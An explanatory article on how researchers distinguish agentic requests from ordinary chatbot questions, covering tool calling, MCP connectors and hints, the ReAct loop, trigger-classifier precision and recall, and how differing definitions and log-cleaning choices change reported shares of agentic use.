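# How agentic queries differ from chatbot questions in real-world use

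## Asking for information and asking for action

People send AI systems two broad kinds of request. Some ask for information or a piece of writing, and the system answers with text. Others ask the system to act for them on a website or in a mailbox or calendar. Researchers call a system that can do this an AI agent and the request an agentic query. A request that only exchanges information is a Q and A query. Chatbots have had a mass audience since late 2022, and researchers have done a good deal of work on what people ask them. Large studies of agentic queries began to appear only at the end of 2025, and most come from the companies that sell the agents.

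Two requests concern the same mailbox. In the first, a person asks, "How do I unsubscribe from promotional emails?" The system writes a paragraph explaining how to open a message, find the unsubscribe link beside the sender's name or at the bottom, click it, and repeat for the next sender. It may have run a quick web search to check where Gmail now puts that link. The exchange ends with the mailbox unchanged, and the person still has to unsubscribe.

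Another person tells the system to unsubscribe them from all promotional emails that arrive more than twice a month. This example comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of Comet Assistant, an agent that the AI search company Perplexity put inside its Comet web browser in July 2025. Five of the six researchers work at Perplexity and one works at Harvard. A system handling this request has more to work out, including what "promotional" means and how far back to count. It searches the mailbox, tallies the messages by sender and drops the senders who write only once or twice a month. Then it goes through the rest. Some unsubscribe links work at once, while others open a page of tick-boxes or require a password. At the end the system writes a short report, but the newsletters would stop even if the person never read it.

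Yang and colleagues distinguish queries roughly by whether the user asks for information or action. In a Q and A query, the user and model exchange information in a conversation, while in an agentic query, the agent carries out a task for the user in an external environment, which is the website or application where the work happens. About 70% of the agentic queries on managing email took place in Gmail.

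### How a text generator changes a mailbox

Both requests go to a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. Usage studies often measure how much a model produces by counting output tokens, the ones it generates.

On its own, such a model can only produce text, so it needs a tool call to act on the mailbox. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains the process with a question about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the user's question and descriptions of the available functions. The model replies with a structured request to run one of them, in this case a weather look-up. The application runs the function and sends the result (25 degrees) back along with everything that came before, and the model then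 writes its answer. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* points out that the model does not run the developer's code directly.

The procedure is the same for a function that deletes messages as for the weather function. Both guides describe functions as a way to fetch data or to take actions. A tool call therefore doesn't prove that anything outside the conversation has changed, which makes it hard to count agentic queries from usage records.

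Many services offer an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A connector uses an API to let the AI system read from an application, such as a mailbox, or act in it. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares to a USB-C port, where one shape of plug works for many devices. In MCP, the AI application is the "host", the connector inside it is the "client", and the service it connects to is the "server", which supplies data and tools.

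MCP lets a developer attach hints to each tool that indicate whether it only reads or also modifies its environment, and whether any modification is destructive. A tool that searches mail would be marked read-only, unlike one that unsubscribes from mailing lists. The defaults are cautious, so a tool with no hints counts as one that makes destructive changes. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that a client must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because nothing guarantees that a tool behaves as its hints suggest.

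Many websites have no connector. On those sites, the agent can use browser control instead, clicking, typing and navigating much as a person would. This is how it gets through the page of tick-boxes that some newsletters make readers complete to unsubscribe.

### Think, act, observe

The mailbox request takes several rounds of tool calls, because the system cannot know which links to click until it has seen who writes and how often. The usual description of these rounds comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting. The model writes out a thought, requests an action, receives an observation, and uses that observation in the next round. Yang and colleagues describe agentic work in the same terms.

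The paper states this precisely. At step t the agent has a context, which is everything it has seen and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here each o is an observation and each a is an action, and the agent picks its next action based on cₜ. ReAct also lets the agent "act" in language by producing a thought. A thought joins the context and can influence later steps, but it has no effect on the external environment and brings back no observation. In the mailbox, "this shop wrote nine times in three months, so it is over the limit" is a thought. Clicking the shop's unsubscribe link is an action, and the confirmation page is an observation.

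Yao and colleagues tested ReAct, which combines reasoning with actions, on four sets of tasks using PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time. Two of the sets were about facts. On Fever, where the model has to check a claim against Wikipedia, ReAct got 60.9% right, against 56.3% for reasoning without any look-ups. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone, 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of failures that the researchers checked by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures from reasoning alone and none of those from ReAct. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action in a loop, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. The scores are old and current models are far stronger, but it is still easy to recognise the trade-off that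 a system that looks things up has less need to invent facts but more chances to get stuck.

The other two sets were a text-based game and a simulated web shop, where the agent has to complete a task rather than answer a question. ReAct used the same cycle for these tasks as for looking up information, and it outperformed systems trained specially for them by 34 percentage points in the game and 10 in the shop.

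One instruction can set off dozens of these rounds, so the studies use terms for larger units. A turn is one message from the user and everything the system does in response. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) defines a session as one or more related turns that share a context, so that earlier messages and tool results remain available. The whole unsubscribing job is a single turn. If the person then writes "put the school newsletter back", that starts a second turn in the same session.

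### Many steps, nothing changed

The number of steps a system takes does not distinguish agents from chatbots, as the Wikipedia experiments show. The agent there had three functions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. It could go through the loop several times on one question, but it could not edit Wikipedia.

Longer research works the same way. If someone asks for a report on the heat pump market, the system may run forty searches and read a hundred pages, then return a text. Perplexity Search, an "answer engine" from 2022 that synthesises cited answers to questions, does a small version of this every time. Perplexity Computer, released in February 2026, can do a much larger version. It is a general-purpose agent that can browse, write code, create documents and delegate parts of a job to subordinate agents. Research and analysis is its largest category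 of use, at about a quarter of queries. Some of that work produces files or touches other applications, but research doesn't inherently require either.

Yang and colleagues describe a harder case in their appendix. A user asks Comet Assistant for a round-trip flight between Boston and San Diego for a machine-learning conference, preferably direct, late at night and cheap. The agent writes a three-item to-do list and, because the user gave no dates, looks up when the conference takes place. It then searches a flight site, filtering for nonstop flights, departure time and price. Few flights match, so it widens the dates and finds that overnight flights a day earlier cost much less. It clicks on the cheapest outbound flight and moves on to the return. Then it stops and presents its recommendations, having controlled a browser throughout but bought nothing.

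A task can also change something in very few steps. Sending an email can take one tool call, and nobody can unsend it an hour later. The number of steps measures how much work the system did, but not whether it changed anything.

### Three ways to draw the line

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Researchers who want to count agentic use therefore have to choose one, and the three largest bodies of evidence each use a different definition.

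Yang and colleagues use the narrowest definition. They count a query as agentic if the agent takes control of the browser, or takes action in an outside application through an MCP connector or an API call. They exclude web search and code interpreters (tools that run small programs for the model) because these exchange information with the outside world without manipulating it. This definition comes closest to the ordinary sense of asking for action, but it is not a clean test of whether anything changed. The flight search meets it because the agent controlled a browser. Requests to find or summarise emails also meet it, and the study lists them among its agentic tasks.

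Anthropic uses a broader definition: an agent is an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, such as running code. It chose this definition partly because of limits in its data. Much of the data comes from other firms' software, which calls Anthropic's models through an API, and Anthropic can't reliably group those calls into sessions, so it studies tool calls one at a time. Retrieving a patient's medical records counts as an agent's action in this data, although it only reads information. The rest of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow whole sessions.

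In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's researchers Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classify all use of ChatGPT, the company's general chatbot, as conversational and all use of Codex, its platform for coding and other delegated work, as agentic. They do this for brevity and say in a footnote that the distinction "is not absolute". The same footnote reports that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT has far more users, it may well have had more tool-using turns in total than Codex. The researchers add that tool use is an imperfect guide to whether a task is agentic, because a simple conversation can include a look-up and an agentic job can need few tools.

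The same five requests come out differently under each rule:

| Request | Action in a browser or outside application | Any tool call | Product label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I unsubscribe from promotional emails?", answered without a search | No | No | Only in Codex |
| A market report from forty web searches | No | Yes | Only in Codex |
| Running code to find errors in a spreadsheet | No | Yes | Only in Codex |
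| "Which shops email me more than twice a month?", answered from the mailbox | Yes | Yes | Only in Codex |
| "Unsubscribe me from them" | Yes | Yes | Only in Codex |

The rules agree on the mailbox requests at the top and bottom, unless someone types the how-to question into Codex or the instruction into ChatGPT. They differ on all the requests in between, which make up a lot of real use. Percentages of "agentic" use from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing which of the middle rows each percentage includes.

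Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use a different criterion in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute. They accept that chatbots use tools too, but define an agent as a system that runs in a loop and determines for itself how to accomplish the task. By that definition, the forty-search market report could well be an agent's work, even though it changes nothing on the websites.

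The line has also moved within Perplexity. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, which compares Search with Computer, includes a Computer session only if it used at least one execution tool, meaning a tool that does more than find and digest information. Running code and creating a file both count. The Comet study had excluded the code interpreter six months earlier, although Jeremy Yang is a contact author on both papers. The change suits Computer, whose users often want a finished document or spreadsheet, but it moves the third row of the table from one side of the line to the other.

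## How a product decides whether to answer or to act

In 2025, users of Perplexity's Comet browser typed questions and instructions into the same box, and software predicted which messages needed the agent. At the end of 2026, ChatGPT users select a mode before typing, and the model then decides whether to open a browser, use a connector or just reply.

Products can route a request in three ways, and often combine them. The user can pick a mode, a separate model called a trigger classifier can predict whether the agent should start, or the main model can make a tool call instead of answering directly. The route affects what researchers can learn from a usage log, because an entry marked "agentic" may record a user's choice in one product and a software prediction in another.

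### The user picks a mode

According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, current in December 2026, users of the desktop app choose ChatGPT or Codex from a menu, and within ChatGPT they use a toggle to switch between Chat and Work. Chat is for everyday questions, Work is an agent for longer jobs that produce something finished, such as a spreadsheet or a report, and Codex is for software. *Get started with ChatGPT Work* (Stegall, 2026) recommends Chat for a quick answer, a rewrite or help with one part of a task. By that advice, a question about how to unsubscribe from newsletters belongs in Chat, and an instruction to do it belongs in Work.

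Perplexity has a similar switch between Ask, its ordinary search mode, and Computer. Perplexity's *What is Computer?* describes the difference this way: "One gives you answers. The other takes action." Its sample request for Computer is to research five competitors, compare their prices, make a slide deck and email it to the team. Most of that is research and writing, and only the email reaches anyone else, but the mode applies to the whole request.

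Choosing an agentic mode is good evidence, but not proof, that the user expected more than a paragraph of text. Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a guide for staff and students at a Californian university, notes that Chat and Work can both answer questions. If a researcher classifies requests by product label, a person who leaves the toggle on Work and asks for the capital of Mongolia has made an agentic request. In figures from Johnston and colleagues, about four in ten Codex turns in the sample week used no external tool, which suggests this problem is not rare.

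Prices and usage limits also shift requests from one mode to the other. OpenAI's earlier agent, since replaced by Work, was started from a tools menu or by typing "/agent", and it allowed 40 messages a month on the Plus plan and 400 on Pro, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. Perplexity's Ask searches are unlimited for subscribers, while Computer tasks use up credits. Users who are running low have a reason to ask for instructions and do the task themselves. The log will then contain a question from someone who would rather have delegated the job.

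Some agentic work now starts without a message from the user. Users of Work can set up a task that runs whenever a new email arrives in Gmail or someone posts in a Slack channel. The user chose action once, when setting up the task, perhaps months earlier, and the agent may have run hundreds of times since. Counting runs will therefore give a very different picture of that person's use than counting requests.

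### The model picks a tool

In Work, the user describes the outcome and the model chooses how to achieve it. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT decides when to use the cloud browser, a remote browser that the agent operates for the user, so users don't need to select it. To track a parcel, for example, ChatGPT might take the order details from a connected email account and then open the courier's website. Users who want a particular tool can type "@" and choose from a list, which OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives as Computer, Browser and Chrome.

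The model replies in text or makes a tool call depending on its training and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before the user's message. The product doesn't need a separate step to make this choice.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, measured how much each of these matters for web search. A search alone doesn't make a query agentic, but the model triggers it the same way it would trigger a click or an email. The researchers sent the same 1,000 opening messages from real conversations to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825.

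They then swapped the search instructions between three OpenAI models, using system prompts that outsiders had reverse-engineered and published. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 prompts. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions it searched on 478, still more than three times the 140 on which GPT-5.3-chat searched with those same instructions. Giving GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's instructions raised its count only to 169, so most of the difference came from the models rather than their instructions.

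Searching did not reliably improve answers. Amani and colleagues had an automated judge score replies out of five, with and without search, for the prompts where each model had chosen to search. With search, GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy rose from 2.81 to 3.50, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29, though its answers became somewhat more complete. Replies to prompts that the models had chosen to answer without searching scored higher still, and the researchers conclude that models are quite good at recognising when they don't need to search. That may be right, but those prompts could also just be easier, and the researchers did not include a run with search forced on.

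The rates also depend heavily on the setting. In conversations that Claude app users donated to the same project, 1,696 of 64,354 turns (2.6%) involved a web search, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the experiment. The two figures are compatible because the donated conversations had different prompts and system prompts and covered a longer period. Given this variation, a company that replaces its model can see the share of tool-using queries jump even if users' requests stay the same.

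### Comet's trigger classifier

In 2025, Perplexity's Comet agent relied on predictions from classifiers, according to a footnote by Yang and colleagues. One classifier decided whether to start browser control. The others covered particular applications, with a separate classifier for each connector.

The browser-control classifier is a supervised model, meaning that it learned from examples with the right answer attached. Here the examples were user queries labelled as showing or not showing agentic intent. It used five features:

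- the current query
- the page the user was viewing
- the user's earlier queries in the same conversation
- the connectors the user had enabled
- the number of attachments

The wording of a query alone would not be enough to decide whether to answer or act. "Add the blue one" is an instruction on a shop's product page and nonsense almost anywhere else. "Yes, go ahead" makes sense only after an earlier query. A request to email a colleague is easier to carry out if the user has connected a mailbox. The reason for considering attachments is less obvious, and the footnote doesn't explain it, but a person who uploads three documents may well want a summary and no browsing.

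The labels used to train such a classifier limit what it can learn. A labeller who reads "find me a cheap flight to San Diego" has to guess whether the person wanted a list of fares or wanted the product to search for flights in a browser, and the person may not have thought about it. The classifier's accuracy measures how often it matches those guesses.

The classifier described here may no longer route requests in Comet. Yang and colleagues' data ends on October 22, 2025, because Perplexity began rolling out a new agent the next day. In September 2026, Perplexity also began requiring Computer credits for browser control, as Cubbins (2026) reported in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

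### What the reported scores mean

A classifier of this kind gives each query a score, and the agent starts if the score is above a threshold. Comparing its decisions with the labels gives four possible outcomes. A true positive is an agentic query that starts the agent, and a false positive is a non-agentic query that starts it. A false negative is an agentic query that fails to start the agent, and a true negative is a non-agentic query that rightly gets an ordinary answer. Three rates follow:

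precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

false-positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

Yang and colleagues report precision and recall of 0.90 at what they call the optimal threshold. In the validation data, 90% of the agent's starts were correct, and it started on 90% of the agentic queries. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but can lower recall.

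They also report a ROC-AUC of 0.95, which is the probability that a randomly chosen agentic query scores higher than a randomly chosen non-agentic one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest.

Precision depends on the share of agentic queries in the data, while recall and the false-positive rate don't, provided the queries of each kind stay similar. Yang and colleagues don't report that share for their validation set, so readers can't calculate the false-positive rate from the published scores.

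The same published precision and recall can fit very different false-positive rates, depending on what share of the queries are agentic. Suppose the set had 1,000 queries, half of them agentic. Recall of 0.90 means 450 correct starts. Precision of 0.90 means those 450 were nine-tenths of all starts, so another 50 starts were false. Those 50 came from 500 non-agentic queries, a false-positive rate of 10%. If the set had 10,000 queries, of which 500, or 5%, were agentic, the same scores would again mean 450 correct starts and 50 false ones. But the 50 would come from 9,500 non-agentic queries, so the rate would be about 0.53%, lower by a factor of 19.

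### False starts and missed starts

An agent might start acting when the user only wanted an answer. For example, someone with Gmail open might ask how to unsubscribe from promotional emails, and the agent might take over the tab and begin opening messages. The user can watch its steps and stop it at any time, according to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents hosted at MIT. But the study counts a query as agentic once the agent takes control of the browser, so the question would still be recorded as an instruction.

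When a product answers a request that the user wanted it to act on, the exchange looks like an ordinary chatbot reply. The user writes "unsubscribe me from these" and gets a paragraph on where to find the link. The log records this as an answered Q and A query, just like the thousands of others where the user wanted an answer. A persistent user may try again with blunter wording. TechSpot's *Comet*, a page of tips for the browser, recommends the phrase "take control of my browser". The log then has two entries for the same request, a question and an instruction. If the user gives up and does the job by hand, the log doesn't show that they wanted the product to do it.

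Yang and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error. They also drop the rare queries that triggered more than one browser-control or connector call, to infer the user's intent more cleanly. This removes some confusing cases, but not false starts that consist of a single call.

Connectors add more chances of error. Suppose a user has enabled five, and their five classifiers and the one for browser control each have the 0.53% false-positive rate from the example above. If errors are independent, a plain question would set off at least one of the six about 3.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues give no scores for the connector classifiers, so this figure only illustrates how small rates add up.

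The agent that replaced the one in the study asks for permission before acting directly in the browser, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs*. This prompt reduces many false starts to a small interruption, but it doesn't help with missed starts. It could also improve the data if Perplexity records the refusals, because a user who declines has in effect labelled the query.

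### A million queries

The following illustrative figures apply the published precision and recall to a million hypothetical queries, under two assumptions about the validation set and two about how many users wanted the product to act.

| | Validation set half agentic; 5% of users want action | Validation set 5% agentic; 1% of users want action |
|---|---|---|
| Queries where the user wanted action | 50,000 | 10,000 |
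| Correct starts | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Missed starts | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| False starts | 95,000 | about 5,200 |
| All starts | 140,000 | about 14,200 |
| Share of queries logged as agentic | 14% | 1.42% |
| Share of starts that were correct | 32% | 63% |

With the half-agentic validation set, the log has nearly three times as many agentic queries as users intended, and two-thirds of them are mislabeled. The classifier is no worse than its scores suggest, but 950,000 people asked a question, and the tenth of them whose queries were misclassified as agentic outnumber all the people who wanted action.

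The error in the second column is smaller, but the logged share is still 42% too high. Missed and false starts cancel out only when live traffic has the same mix as the validation set. If both were 5% agentic, there would be 5,000 missed starts and 5,000 false starts. The logged share would then be correct at 5%, although a tenth of the entries logged as agentic would be wrong.

False positives also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 2% of queries from one group of users and 8% from another call for action. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the logged shares would be 11.6% and 16.4%, so a fourfold difference would look like a factor of 1.4. With a rate of 0.53%, they would be about 2.3% and 7.7%, much closer to the true shares.

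The reported ROC-AUC of 0.95 suggests that Comet's validation set was fairly balanced, if Perplexity calculated all the published scores on the same data. With a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of only 0.53%, an ROC curve of the usual bowed shape has an area of at least 0.947. The reported 0.95 is barely above this minimum, so the classifier would have to rank the remaining tenth of agentic queries hardly better than at random. With a false-positive rate of 10%, as in the balanced case, the minimum is 0.90, and a score of 0.95 is unremarkable.

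The 10% figure probably reflects hard cases, which developers often use to fill a balanced set, such as how-to questions asked on the page where the action would happen. Most live questions are nothing like that, so the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic could be far below 10%. If a tenth of all questions in Comet set off the agent, it would take over the page wrongly in two out of three starts, which would have irritated people enough for Perplexity to notice.

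### Working back to what users wanted

The share of queries in which the agent acted is a matter of record. The share in which the user wanted it to act has to be estimated. If the error rates are known, the estimate takes one line of algebra. Starts come from agentic queries at the rate of recall and from all other queries at the false-positive rate, so:

observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

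Rearranged, this gives:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For the first column of the table, it gives (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%. For the second, it gives (0.0142 − 0.0053) / (0.90 − 0.0053), or about 1%.

The formula can also show that an assumed false-positive rate is wrong. If a log had an observed share of 5% and the assumed false-positive rate were 10%, the estimated true share would be negative. That is impossible, so the assumed rate must be wrong for that traffic. Researchers outside Perplexity can't run even this check on Comet from the study's growth chart, because Yang and colleagues mask the absolute number of agentic queries there.

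When few users want action, the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. With the observed share of 1.42%, a false-positive rate of 0.53% implies that 1% of queries called for action, while a rate of 1% implies that only about 0.47% did. Telling those two rates apart takes a lot of labelled data, because 1,000 non-agentic queries would produce about five false positives at the lower rate and ten at the higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

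The correction also assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in live use as in validation. Both may change as users learn which phrases start the agent, or differ between groups such as students working on online exercises and managers using calendars. A company could check by having people label what users wanted in a random sample of live queries, including those where the agent never started. A sample of only the queries that started the agent would reveal false starts but miss every request the product wrongly treated as a question.

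## Labelling a usage log

A usage log is a product's record of what people asked and what the software did. To produce a figure such as "4% of queries were agentic" from a log, a researcher chooses a unit to count, removes unsuitable records, applies a classification rule to the rest, usually labels the purpose of each request, and checks a sample by hand. Each step can change the percentage, and the large studies handled these steps differently.

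Dubois and colleagues list what a log can contain: the user's messages and any standing instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' outputs, and details such as times, token counts and error codes. Usage studies add the product and, for a browser agent, the website. If someone asks for a dentist's appointment to be added to their calendar, the log might contain the message, a call to the calendar's "create event" function with a date and title, the calendar's confirmation, the model's closing sentence, and the time of each.

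Few researchers see all of that. To protect privacy, the classifiers that labelled Comet queries were given a reworded description of what the user seemed to want, along with earlier queries and the website. If that description is wrong, the label will probably be wrong too. Other logs begin later in the process. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied a search service that outside agents call. The service's log has seven fields: a record number, a network address, the search query, the number of documents requested, a setting for how hard to search, the collection searched and the time. An agent wrote the query, and the log doesn't include any request a person may have made to the agent.

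### Choosing what to count

Researchers can count tool calls, turns, sessions or users. Suppose a person asks an assistant nine questions about restaurants and then has it book a table. Only the last of the ten turns is agentic, so the agentic share is 10% of turns but 100% of sessions. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* uses the session as its main unit because people may split the same task into different numbers of queries in Search and in Computer.

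"Session" also means different things in different datasets. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It calls one run of the agent a session and a series of runs on the same piece of work a task. Most other studies would call the run a turn and the series a session. *AgentLogs* has 635,886 sessions in 363,624 tasks, so a reader who assumed the usual meaning would overcount sessions by 75%.

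Some logs don't mark sessions. Researchers who study human searches usually count a new session after a 30-minute gap, but agents can send several unrelated searches from one address within seconds. Ning and colleagues therefore compared each new query with the sessions still open at that address. They added it to the session it continued most closely, or started a new one if none was close enough. A gap of more than ten minutes always ended a session. This grouped 14.44 million requests into 3.97 million sessions. The limit probably split few real sessions, since only 0.92% of the query pairs that their model judged continuous were more than ten minutes apart.

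### What the Comet study left out

Yang and colleagues removed several kinds of users and queries before counting. Some removals protect privacy and others make the labels cleaner, but each leaves some usage out of the results.

Comet shows new users sample agentic queries as a demonstration. The study excludes these because otherwise many "agent users" might be people who clicked on a suggestion once. As a result, it can't show how many people tried the agent that way, or how many of them later made a request of their own.

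The study also leaves out enterprise customers and users in Perplexity's government programme. About 30% of the agentic queries were for professional purposes, but these came from individual accounts, so the professional share across all Comet users could well be higher.

The data also excludes queries made in incognito mode and queries from people who were logged out, deleted their accounts during the study, or refused to let Perplexity keep their data for training. These people had good reason to expect privacy, and they may also be the ones who give an agent its most sensitive tasks, such as booking a clinic appointment or applying for a new job while still employed. Nobody outside Perplexity can tell how much these exclusions change the results.

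Of the study's exclusions, the removal of queries with more than one browser-control or connector call is the most likely to distort the picture of what agents do. A browser-control call presumably covers a whole stretch of clicking and typing, since the flight search in the study's appendix needed many clicks. But a request to find an invoice in the mailbox and put its due date in the calendar would need two connectors, so it would be excluded. Yang and colleagues say such cases were rare in Comet in 2025. They may not be rare in newer agents, since sessions that used a connector in the Computer study made 15 connector calls on average. Applying the same exclusion there could remove many of the tasks people connect their applications for.

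Software can also write misleading records. In AgentLogs, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between November 24 and December 8, 2025 were code review requests, which are rare in the rest of the log. People kept requesting reviews afterwards, so Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these requests as agent sessions. If so, a chart of sessions per day that ignored session type would show a false surge in agent use.

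### Four rules

Once the log is clean, the researcher needs a rule for deciding which records are agentic. The simplest rule is to go by the product label, as OpenAI's researchers did for Codex and ChatGPT. This uses only one field of each record and works even when researchers can't see the tool calls.

Another rule counts any turn with a tool call as agentic. Johnston and colleagues checked their labels this way and found tool calls in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. At those rates, ChatGPT had more tool-using turns in total if it had more than 2.75 times as many turns as Codex. If it had ten times as many, the product label would identify only 22% of all tool-using turns.

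That doesn't make the any-tool rule better, because most tool calls in a chat product are web searches. Amani and colleagues found that search dominated tool use in all four of the chat apps they studied, occurring in 6.1% of turns in ChatGPT, 5.6% in Grok, 4.8% in DeepSeek and 2.6% in Claude. Most of the people behind those turns wanted an answer and got one. The conversations date from when chatbots searched less, which helps explain why these rates are so far below 21.9%.

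The Computer study counts only sessions with at least one execution tool. It sorts the tools as follows:

| Tool name in the log | What it does | Execution tool? |
|---|---|---|
| search_web | Searches the web | No |
| fetch_url | Opens a web page and reads it | No |
| search_vertical | Searches a specialised index, such as news | No |
| navigate | Clicks through linked pages | No |
| read | Reads a document | No |
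| submit_answer and similar | Delivers the written answer | No |
| bash | Runs a command on a computer | Yes |
| js_repl | Writes and runs a piece of code | Yes |
| write, edit | Creates or changes a file | Yes |
| computer | Clicks or types in a web application | Yes |
| browser_task | Completes a job of several steps in a browser | Yes |
| call_external_tool | Uses a connected service | Yes |
| deploy_website, start_server | Puts a site online or starts a server | Yes |
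| find | Locates a file or phrase in a project | Yes |
| system_diagnostic | Inspects a system's state and logs | Yes |
| share_file | Exports and delivers a file | Yes |

The list separates what a search product does from what it doesn't do, rather than reading from changing. The researchers made it to estimate how much work a person would still have to do by hand after getting an answer from Search. Finding a phrase in a folder of files counts as execution, even though it changes nothing, because Search can't look through its users' project folders. Clicking through linked pages doesn't count, because Search can already read those pages for them.

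The last rule is Comet's, which counts only browser control and actions through a connector or API.

### Ten requests under four rules

The log below is an invented example for a company that sells a chat product and an agent. Each line is one turn, and the last column shows whether the system changed anything in a website, application or account outside the conversation.

| | Request, and what the system did | Product label | Any tool | Execution tool | Browser or connector | Changed something outside |
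|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What is a fixed-rate mortgage?" Replied without tools | No (chat) | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | "When does the post office close today?" Ran one web search | No (chat) | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | "What would I pay each month on this loan?" Ran a short program | No (chat) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | "Report on the heat pump market." Ran forty searches and read a hundred pages | Yes (agent) | Yes | No | No | No |
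| 5 | "Write to my landlord about the boiler." Drafted an email in the chat, which the user later sent by hand | No (chat) | No | No | No | No |
| 6 | "Which of these three shops has the kettle cheapest?" Took control of the browser, followed links and read the prices | Yes (agent) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | "Dentist, Tuesday at 3." Added a calendar entry through a connector | No (chat) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
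| 8 | "Buy the cheapest one." Controlled the browser and filled in the checkout form | Yes (agent) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | "What is the capital of Mongolia?" Replied without tools | Yes (agent) | No | No | No | No |
| 10 | "Which clients wrote to me this week?" Read the mailbox through a connector | No (chat) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Share of the ten | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Three of the rules give the same share, 40%, but the purchase is the only request all three count. The product label and the execution-tool rule disagree on six of the ten lines. Two studies could therefore report the same percentage while describing largely different behaviour.

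Like the San Diego flight search, the price comparison (line 6) is agentic under Comet's definition even though the agent only read information. Under the execution-tool rule, it isn't agentic if the agent only follows links, but it is if the agent types "kettle" into a shop's search box, because that counts as using a web application. This makes no difference to the shop or the user. Reading the mailbox (line 10) is agentic under both rules, because neither depends on whether the agent receives or sends information.

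Real Comet queries often involve this kind of reading. For example, 93% of queries about flights and other transport included searching, while 9.5% included booking.

The email to the landlord (line 5) shows the opposite problem. No rule counts it, even though text written by the system reached someone outside the conversation. If the agent had used a connector to save the same text as a draft in the user's mailbox, the any-tool, execution-tool and Comet rules would all have counted it, but the landlord would have received nothing until the user pressed "send". The share of agentic queries can therefore be low even when a lot of AI-written text reaches other people.

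File format also affects the label. The market report (line 4) has no execution tool because the system delivered it as an answer. If the system had saved the same report as a document, line 4 would count as using one.

The result also depends on whether turns or sessions are counted. Lines 6 and 8 could easily be two turns of one session about kettles. Under the Computer study's rule, a session is agentic if it uses at least one execution tool, so the purchase would make the price comparison part of an agentic session. The execution-tool share would then be four in nine sessions, rather than four in ten turns.

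### Labels on the tools themselves

None of the four rules isolates the two requests that changed something, the calendar entry and the purchase. MCP's read-only and destructive hints seem to offer a way to do this, since a researcher could look up each tool in the log and copy its label.

Too many of the labels are blank. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 randomly chosen MCP servers with 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of the tools had no hints. Developers seem to annotate either all of a server's tools or none of them, since 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none. In an earlier hand-picked sample, the share of tools without hints was 17.3 points lower, because such samples contain many reference servers, which developers use as models and which do have hints. A researcher who followed MCP's cautious defaults would label all 1,626 tools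 without hints as destructive, including any that only search.

A filled-in label can be uninformative too. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found fewer blanks in its sample (26.0% of tools), but one publisher did much of the labelling. Nearly 40% of the tools had the same combination of four hints, including "read-only" and "non-destructive". The paper concludes that the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone chose it.

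Even perfect hints would solve only part of the problem, because a hint describes what a tool can do, not what it did on a particular occasion. Hints could separate the mailbox search from the calendar entry, which use different functions, but not the price comparison from the purchase if both went through the same general browser tool.

The same difficulty affects the largest attempt to sort tools by their effects. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that can operate a browser or a whole computer. These count as action tools even when an agent uses them only to read.

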